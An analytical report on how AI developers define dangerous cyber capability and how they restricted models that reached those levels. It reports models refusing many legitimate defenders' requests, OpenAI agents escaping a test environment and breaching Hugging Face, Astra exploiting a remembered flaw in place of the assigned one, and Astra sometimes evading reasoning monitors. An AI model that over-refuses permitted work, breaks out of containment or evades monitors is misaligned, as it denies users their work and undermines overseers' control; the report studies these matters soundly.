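In its October 2026 report on digital threats, Microsoft makes more cautious claims about real attacks. As quoted by Help Net Security, the company found that in most campaigns it observes, people still choose the targets, make the operational decisions and carry out "the most complex intrusions". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, the company also wrote of attackers' uses of AI that "none of these represent new attack methods", though it considers the increase in speed and scale an immediate problem.

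This is some evidence that the best human hackers are still better at the hardest work, since attackers would presumably give that work to AI if AI did it better. But many attackers can't use the strongest models, so they may have no choice but to rely on people. Microsoft's observations also cover only July 2025 to June 2026, before the release of ARTEX and GPT-6 Astra.

Microsoft expects the current limits to fade soon and doesn't expect the human role to last. It says that finding a flaw and turning it into an attack, which once required experts, now often means "simply writing a prompt". It also cites a test in which Mythos and GPT-5.5 took over an undefended company network in 32 steps, but this appears to be AISI's range, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. In real attacks, Microsoft has seen only a small number of AI-run intrusions that resemble JADEPUFFER, an automated ransomware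 attack documented in July 2026.

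## How do AI developers define a dangerous level of cyber capability?

AI developers define a dangerous level of cyber capability in different ways. OpenAI's main framework assigns a lower danger level to models that increase the number of familiar attacks and a higher one to models that enable new kinds of attack. Google DeepMind has a single level, based on how much harm a model could add. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, and Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold. Under most of these definitions, a model that only made ordinary cybercriminals more productive would not trigger extra safeguards.

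Developers set capability thresholds so that they have promised safeguards before they have a finished model to sell. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member company has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also admits that setting thresholds for these threats can be hard.

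### OpenAI's four levels of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of cyber risk and gave a reason for each.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help with tasks like translation and data analysis, but not meaningfully carry out parts of an attack | These tasks slow attackers down, but the skills are not very specialised |
| Medium | Make attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Carrying out attacks is a scarce skill, so this would improve their quality or increase their number |
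| High | Develop demonstration exploits for valuable flaws in hardened targets without human help, or carry out such an operation from a detailed plan | These exploits are scarce, and attackers of many skill levels could use them |
| Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels, across all software projects, without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets from a broad goal | One attacker could cause a catastrophe, and new kinds of operation are unpredictable |

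OpenAI's Medium level almost purely reflects the view that AI makes ordinary cybercrime faster. OpenAI said the level included groups that rely on phishing, purchased capabilities and other known methods. Its rules allowed it to release a model that was still at Medium after safeguards, so it was prepared to accept a doubling of such groups' speed.

OpenAI left the ability to find weaker flaws out of its definition of the High level. Attackers could already buy those flaws cheaply on exploit markets, so a model that found more of them wouldn't remove a real obstacle.

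### High and Critical since 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines only two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gives two ways a model could do this. It could run a whole attack on a "reasonably hardened" target by itself, or it could find "operationally relevant" flaws and exploit them without human help.

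The Critical level also has two criteria, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's framework places acceleration at the lower level, High, and novelty at the higher level, Critical. Under its general descriptions of the levels, which also apply to biological weapons, High capabilities increase "existing risk vectors", while Critical ones could create a "qualitatively new threat vector". At the High level, OpenAI worries that automation could greatly increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks" and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At the Critical level, it worries that a single person could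 hack military or industrial systems.

The division isn't exact. A model that automatically finds and exploits zero-days could be rated High if the flaws are useful to attackers, even though the novel-capability view is largely about such flaws. High would also cover a model that turns patches into working attacks, as Google says the program exploit_agent does.

A model could reach the Critical level without doing anything that the best human experts couldn't. People have found zero-days in hardened systems for decades, but a model that found them in many such systems without human help would be new.

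The word "novel" is harder to apply. OpenAI's examples are new zero-days and new methods of command and control, meaning the ways attackers communicate with machines they have taken over. The 2025 espionage campaign would probably not count as novel by those examples, because the attackers used familiar techniques. But Anthropic thought the way an agent had strung those techniques together was new, and someone at OpenAI could reasonably use the word the same way.

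OpenAI also made the Critical threshold much easier to meet between the two versions by changing "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The 2025 rationale still refers to exploits for "all software", apparently a leftover from 2023. For the High level, OpenAI replaced "hardened" with "reasonably hardened" and dropped its reference to novel exploitation techniques. It also removed the Medium level, which had covered models that double a skilled attacker's speed.

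OpenAI has a second reason for its High threshold, unrelated to criminals. A model that could hack and also act alone for long periods might get around OpenAI's monitoring and its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs models. That would make every other risk harder to track. A developer could therefore want a cyber threshold even if it fully accepted the acceleration view of crime.

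### How much harm, and compared with what?

OpenAI designed these levels to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a very high threshold for ordinary crime. If AI tripled every kind of internet crime that Americans reported in 2025, their reported losses would rise by about $42 billion a year. Many losses go unreported, and this figure excludes other countries, but one model's effect on one type of fraud would almost certainly be below OpenAI's threshold.

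OpenAI's definition of High therefore refers to acceleration, but only acceleration that could lead to a disaster. OpenAI says it set this threshold high on purpose so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safeguards deal with many smaller harms.

OpenAI also requires the harm to be "net new" before it tracks a type of capability in this way. A harm is net new if, without frontier AI, it could not be caused at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker using tools such as those available in 2021. An old attack can therefore be net new if AI makes it far cheaper or lets a beginner carry it out.

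Whether a capability counts as dangerous also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Criminals could already rent ransomware in 2021, so a model that only wrote ransomware would add little. But a developer can't use this comparison to dismiss a harm just because a competitor's latest model would also make it possible.

### Lower barriers or greater impact

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers or "significantly increasing the potential impact" of their operations.

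Lower barriers change who can attack. Greater impact could come from using known methods on more victims, or from attacks that nobody could mount before. Either change is enough to meet the definition, so it covers both views without ranking them.

The document also sets a much lower bar for harm, covering the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. The 2025 framework's financial threshold for severe harm is hundreds of times higher. A cyberattack that shut down a large manufacturer could plausibly cause $1 billion in losses. But thousands of separate frauds worth the same amount would not normally count as one incident, so this definition also covers large attacks more readily than ordinary crime.

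OpenAI sorts models into three cyber tiers:

- *Tier 1*: the model offers no more than public resources, or gives material technical help to operations that use known methods.
- *Tier 2*: the model gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks, in the same ways as at High.
- *Tier 3*: the model meets what is almost word for word the Critical definition.

The mention of small organisations in Tier 2 fits Lim's argument that moderately skilled groups gain the most from AI. The tier's examples combine scaling up existing attacks with "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws, so it is unclear whether a model that only scaled up existing attacks would qualify.

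The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, has matching language. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that draws mainly on the code, describes cyber offence as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical systems and infrastructure, and mentions the same lower barriers and greater impact. Mass phishing is large-scale but not usually sophisticated, so the word "sophisticated" might exclude a lot of crime, although Collier and Clayton found that nearly every cybercrime gets reported as sophisticated.

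METR also offers a sample tier for developers to adapt. It covers models that could carry out damaging attacks autonomously at no greater cost than human experts. A model meets the test if it can succeed half the time on offensive challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.

This is far easier to check than "reasonably hardened", but a fixed number can go out of date quickly. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview already solved tasks of that length every time in AISI's tests. METR presents the tier as an illustration, not a recommendation, and suggests that developers may also want tiers for how much a model helps human attackers.

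### Google DeepMind's single level

Google DeepMind started with two cyber levels in its 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. A model reached the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. It reached the enablement level if it could help an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure.

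The autonomy level covered commodity cybercrime without the human labour, which fits the acceleration view well. The enablement level covered non-experts carrying out attacks that only experts could manage before.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) redefined the level for helping attackers in terms of cost. A model reached it if its help cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. This is the clearest acceleration threshold any of these companies has written, because it applies regardless of whether the attack is new or who carries it out.

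Later that year Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to single out the most critical threats. The version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in force since April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026) has one cyber level and no separate level for autonomy. A model reaches the cyber level if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

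That phrase can mean that the total expected harm has to be severe or that individual events have to be. Suppose one model creates a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster, and another leads to 50,000 extra frauds that cost $100,000 each. Both add $5 billion of expected harm, so they are equally dangerous if Google means the total, but only the first counts if it means individual events. The reference to high-impact attacks suggests the second reading, which would leave out most ordinary crime.

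Google also introduced *tracked capability levels* in April 2026 for risks that are significant but not severe. A model that made ordinary cybercrime much more productive would fit that description, but Google created such levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). It says it may add others.

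Google recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for a model that reaches its threshold for dangerous cyber capability. It reasons that defenders could also automate and society could adapt, so the benefits of stricter security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. This argument is more convincing for a large number of familiar attacks than for a sudden attack through an unknown flaw.

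### Meta's outcomes and Anthropic's missing threshold

Meta defines a dangerous level of cyber capability by starting from the disastrous outcomes it wants to prevent. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), one of twelve developer policies that METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes three such outcomes for cyber. In the first, a model automatically takes over a company-sized network that follows best practice. In the second, a model finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. The third is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams.

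The fraud outcome is ordinary crime on a much larger scale, and Meta's policy is the only one of these to name it as a disaster in its own right. Meta then rates risk by how much the model contributes. Risk is critical if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios that lead to such an outcome, and high if it gives significant uplift but not enough to carry the scenario out. The "uniquely enable" standard is hard to meet because criminals can also hire people or use another company's model.

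Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no capability threshold for cyber in the version effective from July. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already had this gap. It listed cyber operations as something to investigate but set no formal threshold. This may be because Anthropic reserves the policy for the very worst harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Few cyberattacks would qualify, though Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason.

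Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's law, which covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers. Anthropic is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, and this framework probably explains how the Forum could report that every member names cyber as a key risk.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview even though its main policy had no cyber threshold. A company can be cautious without a formal rule, but outsiders then have less basis for predicting how it will handle the next model, or for objecting if it does nothing.

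### The definitions side by side

The table covers the main definitions. "Any" means that the definition doesn't limit the attacker or target.

| Definition | Attacker | Target | Autonomy | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023, Medium | Existing operators, including low-level groups | Any | People lead, the model speeds them up | Better or more attacks |
| OpenAI 2023, High | Many skill levels | Hardened | Full, though people may supply a detailed plan | Far better or more numerous professional attacks |
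| OpenAI 2023, Critical | Even a single attacker | All software, or hardened targets | Full, from a broad goal | Catastrophe |
| OpenAI 2025, High | Any | Reasonably hardened, or anything with a useful flaw | Automates whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI 2025, Critical | Even a single attacker | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Full, from a broad goal | Same as High |
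| OpenAI 2026, Tier 2 | Small organisations | Same as 2025 High | Same as 2025 High | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| EU code, as METR restates it | Any, with concern about lower barriers | Includes critical systems | None required | Large |
| METR's sample tier | Any | Any | Full, on eight-hour tasks | More frequent and larger attacks |
| Google 2024, enablement | Amateurs | For example, national infrastructure | None required | Severe |
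| Google 2024, autonomy | Any | Organisations with limited security | Full | Not specified |
| Google 2026 | Any | Any, if the attack is high-impact | None required | Severe |
| Meta 2025 | Any | Well-protected networks, popular software or fraud victims | Full for the network and zero-day outcomes | Catastrophic, including widespread economic damage |
| Anthropic 2026 | No cyber threshold | – | – | – |

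Many of the definitions depend on what the model can do without people, and few on who the attacker is, although much of the argument about AI and crime is about the attacker. Autonomy is easier to test than uplift, which is how much a model helps attackers. A laboratory can test autonomy by leaving a model alone on a cyber range, but to measure uplift it has to compare attackers who have the model with attackers who don't. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it can measure it, which is sensible but favours the dangers that are easiest to measure.

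### A model that triples phishing

Suppose a phishing crew steals 100 working passwords a week. A new model then writes the crew's messages, answers victims and sorts the results. The same people now steal 300 a week. They still run the servers and sell the passwords, and the model finds no zero-days. If the crew's costs stay the same, each password costs a third of what it did.

| Definition | Would the model reach a level of concern? | Reason |
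|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023 | Medium, which allows release | The crew is more than twice as productive |
| OpenAI 2025 | Probably not | The model automates neither a whole operation nor the search for flaws |
| OpenAI 2026 | Tier 1, the lowest | It helps an operation that uses known methods |
| EU code | Probably not | The attacks are numerous but not sophisticated |
| METR's sample tier | No | The model can't run damaging attacks alone |
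| Google 2024 | No | People still do part of the work, and the attacks aren't severe |
| Google early 2025 | No | Costs fall threefold, not tenfold |
| Google 2026 | Probably not | Most phishing isn't a high-impact attack |
| Meta 2025 | Possibly high risk | Large-scale fraud is a listed outcome, but other tools could help the crew too |
| Anthropic 2026 | No | The policy has no cyber threshold |

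The 2023 result depends on what the model does for the crew. If it only translated messages, OpenAI would have rated it Low.

The 2025 result is the least certain. The model removes a bottleneck and leads to more attacks of an existing kind, which is what OpenAI says it fears at High. But both of OpenAI's examples involve automating something this model leaves to people. OpenAI introduces them with "including by", so there may be other ways to qualify. Two careful readers could agree on what the model can do and still disagree on whether it reaches High.

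With a modest improvement, the model could reach High without finding any new flaws. If it also ran the servers, chose the victims, got past their two-factor login and copied out their data, it would be automating a whole operation against targets that are arguably reasonably hardened.

The harm done by a single crew is also hard to judge. Ransomware affiliates buy stolen passwords, and one of the extra 200 a week might give an affiliate access to a hospital's network. Google's definition could in principle include that harm, but nobody testing the model before release could trace it.

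If the crew's activity meets none of the thresholds, the model's effect on phishing wouldn't oblige these companies to delay a release or add special safeguards. The activity would still be unacceptable to them, and OpenAI and Anthropic already ban accounts for phishing.

### Are the thresholds too vague or too high?

A LessWrong post about the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the High level "sounds pretty vague" and the Critical level "sounds extremely high". It also objects to the emphasis on automation, because AI might make human attackers far more capable before it can replace them.

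The complaint that OpenAI's thresholds are vague is fair, because OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" or "many". A company that installs most updates within a month might be reasonably hardened by its industry's standards and still be an easy target for an attacker who can exploit a flaw within hours of the patch's release.

In its governance framework, OpenAI describes a holistic judgement based on test results, expert opinion and outside evaluations, with no single test deciding the matter. It also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied that standard to the model Astra in August, saying the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities.

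Erring on the side of caution makes vague wording less dangerous, but the decision is no easier to check because an outsider still can't tell what evidence would have been enough to rule out a dangerous level of capability.

Anthropic defends flexibility more directly, arguing in its scaling policy that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It would rather have developers make a strong argument for safety, though it concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. METR's eight-hour test illustrates the problem with setting tests in advance, because it is precise but models were apparently beating it within months.

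The 2025 espionage campaign supports the objection about automation. People still approved the main steps, so on a strict reading Claude hadn't automated the operation end to end, but Anthropic estimates that it did most of the tactical work. A threshold that requires every human decision to be automated would miss most of the gain to the attackers. OpenAI could fix this by stating that removing a bottleneck is enough to meet the threshold, even if a person stays involved.

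The claim that Critical is too high looks mistaken if it means that models were unlikely to reach that level soon. Sixteen months after publishing the definition, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached it, and the company has since rated a specialised model Critical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. But the threshold could still be too high if models below it already do serious damage. OpenAI relies on the safeguards at High to prevent that, which makes the vagueness of High more important.

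According to the same post, there is less reason to worry when a company runs a model on its own servers, because the company can withdraw the model if people misuse it, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before anything worse happens. Anthropic's detection of the espionage campaign supports this. But careful attackers may go unnoticed, and no company can switch off a model that runs on the attacker's own computers, as some of exploit_agent's models did.

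There is a reasonable case for leaving ordinary crime out of the thresholds. A phishing crew asks a model for much the same things as a sales team, such as persuasive emails, quick replies and tidy lists. Strict limits on those abilities would affect millions of legitimate users, and criminals could switch to another model. There is a much weaker case for not measuring how much models help with such crime. Google's tracked levels show that a developer can set a lower level with proportionate safeguards. A similar level for cyber could require a company to estimate how much its model helps fraudsters, without treating every model that does as a potential catastrophe.

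OpenAI may change its definitions soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after one of its unreleased models breached the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), emphasises monitoring, alignment and containment during training. These measures address what a model might do to OpenAI or to bystanders on its own initiative, so the rewrite may not define how much help to a human criminal is too much.

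## What did developers do when their models reached those levels?

OpenAI and Anthropic kept building stronger models but reserved the most advanced hacking functions for vetted customers. OpenAI also tightened its internal security and held back some training. The table lists the main decisions in order.

| Date | Model | Cyber rating | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI's upcoming models | Planned for as if High | Not yet released |
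| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Customers, with a trial of extra access for trusted defenders |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None under Anthropic's main policy | Selected partners |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Customers, with safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical not ruled out | OpenAI and its testers, under stricter controls |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Customers from 3 September, with the advanced cyber functions limited to a few testers |
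| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | A few approved customers |

### From High to almost Critical

OpenAI based its first warning on how quickly test scores were rising. GPT-5 solved 27% of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. That December, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. It promised to train models to refuse clearly abusive requests, monitor for attacks, and give trusted defenders greater access.

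The worry at that point was mainly about scale. OpenAI's Fouad Matin said in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* that the company gave the warning mainly because models could work alone for longer, which makes brute-force attacks easier. He added that any defended network would catch such attacks "pretty easily". OpenAI's own description of High in the same week was much more severe and included working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told SC Media that it was important not to "overhype the threats".

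As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the rating, which came with a trial of trusted access. A model can reach High in two ways, so the rating is little evidence of whether OpenAI was more worried about scale or novelty.

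Anthropic had more specific evidence when it restricted Mythos Preview in April, because the model had already found and exploited zero-days. The concern was therefore much closer to one about a new kind of capability.

In July, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical because it could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. GPT-5.6 models were involved that summer when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test and believes they would have prevented the attack. The break-in shows that a model can do real damage without being rated Critical, though it doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since Hugging Face's systems may not have counted as hardened.

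### What does "cannot rule out" commit a developer to?

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It cited a few days of internal tests and expert judgement, but gave no scores. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, stresses that this was not yet a definite classification.

A developer that uses this standard must treat a model as dangerous until tests give it good reason to think otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that at the Critical level this applies long before release, because the company's framework requires safeguards even for models that only its own staff use. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. It moved other work to isolated environments, strengthened the encryption that protects the model from theft, and began monitoring every use of Astra that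 involved tools. It confirmed the rating 25 days later, so waiting for confirmation would have meant running a Critical model without the extra controls during that time.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It did this partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in, not only because of the rating.

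A developer that "cannot rule out" a danger can still release the model to the public. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Axios had described Critical in December 2025 as the level at which models are unsafe to release. The standard also depends on how thoroughly a company tests, since a developer that ran only easy tests, or gave its model poor tools, could wrongly conclude that it had ruled the danger out.

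### The case for rating Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out the evidence on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two zero-days in the process.

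Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built one attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

This is evidence of novelty in OpenAI's sense, since Astra found flaws that nobody had reported and combined them into complete attacks. But the published examples cover only a browser and an operating system, and the threshold requires zero-days in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI may well have more evidence than it published, but outsiders can't check how it concluded that Astra met that requirement.

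At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work. Other customers got a version that can still do defensive tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In tests designed to trick the model into helping an attacker, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software looks for misuse that the model doesn't refuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

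One of the safeguards, OpenAI's monitoring, relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to, and that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Since October

OpenAI again paused training of its strongest models in late September after more incidents with its agents. It resumed in October with better protection and the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

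On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws, and rated it Critical. The evidence this time concerned both scale and novelty. Its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 with the same testing system. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. An attacker would already need an account on the machine to use these exploits.

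To use GPT-6 Cyber, customers must prove their identity, accept limits on what they may attack, and connect only from approved internet addresses, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026). On a test that uses known flaws in common server software, Astra with its safeguards on refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. The two models are much closer in ability, scoring 42.4% and 48.5% respectively on ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing. Vetted customers therefore get a somewhat more capable model, but the bigger difference is that it stops refusing.

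Shao reports that Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions, and that Anthropic's Glasswing programme similarly offers vetted users abilities that its public models might block.

### Are these announcements marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous for general use is also advertising how good the model is. OpenAI has an obvious interest in such advertising. GPT-6 Cyber was its fourth cybersecurity model of 2026, and the company had recently hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. Shao cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. Some coverage also helps promote the models, as when Blockchain News reported the February rating, a warning about risk, as an achievement.

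OpenAI also designed and scored many of the tests itself, as Infobae points out. But outsiders have confirmed much of the ability. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could both complete its simulated attack on a company network and, according to Digital Watch, concluded that the gains weren't limited to one developer's models. AISI later saw Astra beat its hardened range. Mozilla classed the Firefox flaws as serious and began releasing fixes. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that, in a review by two EU cyber agencies, software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 findings they assessed. That review used several models, so it isn't a test of OpenAI's alone.

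These results make it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger to sell products. They don't confirm the ratings, because a Critical rating requires more than finding real flaws, and they don't show that restricting a model was necessary. A company can also have both a dangerous model and a good reason to publicise it. The training pauses are harder to explain as marketing because they delayed products OpenAI wanted to sell, though OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face incident.

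### How much time does restricted access buy?

Restrictions work only while attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. The most obvious alternative is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run privately with its safeguards removed.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones by matching two leading open-weight models with older closed models that performed about as well.

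| Open-weight model | Test | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attacks, scoring below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short-task results more because it has only a few simulated networks. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again. A long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with either version of Opus.

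If the same lag applied to Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027, though AISI cautions against using the lag to make such predictions.

Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives mixed evidence. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed it jointly with AISI. Kimi K3 completed the simulated company attack in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average, it reached only step 17 of 32, about as far as Opus 4.6, which came out in February. It never gained the ability to run its own code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that closed models kept a clear lead on the hardest tests. Open-weight models may therefore catch up on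 ordinary intrusions well before they can write the most difficult exploits.

OpenAI doesn't expect the strongest cyber abilities to stay with a few American companies for long. The delay is useful only if defenders fix flaws in the meantime. Suppose, as in the rough model of patching used earlier, that half of all vulnerable systems are still unpatched 32 days after a fix comes out. If the fix comes out on the first day of a four-month delay, about 7% of systems are still exposed at the end. If finding the flaw and writing the fix take two months, about 27% are.

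Restrictions also slow some of the people who would do this work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI responded in August by dividing Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions, and Daybreak Red offered a specialised model for testing exploits. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers still complain that the limits on Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is fair for routine work, where open-weight models are only months behind, but less so for the hardest exploits, which attackers with those models probably can't write yet either.

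## Which would cause more harm, more ordinary crime or new kinds of attack?

In most years, more ordinary crime would probably cause more harm, because there is already so much of it that even a small increase costs billions of dollars. New kinds of attack could cause more harm on average over many years if AI even slightly raises the chance of a disaster far larger than any past cyberattack. Nobody has measured that chance, and the most serious attempts to estimate AI's effect on cyber risk don't provide it.

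### Attempts, success rates and losses

To estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack, multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × share that succeed × average loss per success

Total harm is the sum of the harm from every kind of attack. For a rare disaster, the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the success rate is roughly the chance that it happens that year.

On the acceleration view, AI mainly increases the number of attempts at kinds of attack that already happen. It may also raise their success rate a little, for instance through better-written scams. On the novel-capability view, AI mainly raises the success rate against hardened targets from close to zero. Losses per successful attack could also rise if attackers reach systems that many people depend on, and new kinds of attack may add to the total harm.

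In an example with invented numbers, criminals make ten million scam attempts a year, 0.1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2,000. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a separate attack that does $10 billion of damage.

| Change | Expected yearly harm before | After | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam attempts triple | $20 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Chance of the large attack rises to 1 in 100 | $10 million | $100 million | $90 million |
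| Chance of the large attack rises only to 1 in 500 | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |

The large attack adds more harm than the scams if its yearly chance rises above 1 in 200. Researchers could count scams to see whether they had tripled, but waiting for the large attack would tell them very little about how likely it is. Ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time if its yearly chance were 1 in 100, and 98% of the time if it were 1 in 500.

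Americans alone reported about $20.9 billion in internet crime losses in 2025, so a 10% increase would add about $2.1 billion a year. The next table shows how much more likely a large attack would have to become to add as much to expected annual losses.

| Damage from one attack | Rise in its yearly chance that adds $2.1 billion |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 21 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 2.1 percentage points |
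| $500 billion | 0.4 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.2 percentage points |

NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage and was potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, according to Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. A 10% rise in American internet crime would do as much harm as one extra NotPetya about every five years. New kinds of attack would do more harm than that only if they were frequent or much larger than any attack so far.

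### What makes an attack expensive?

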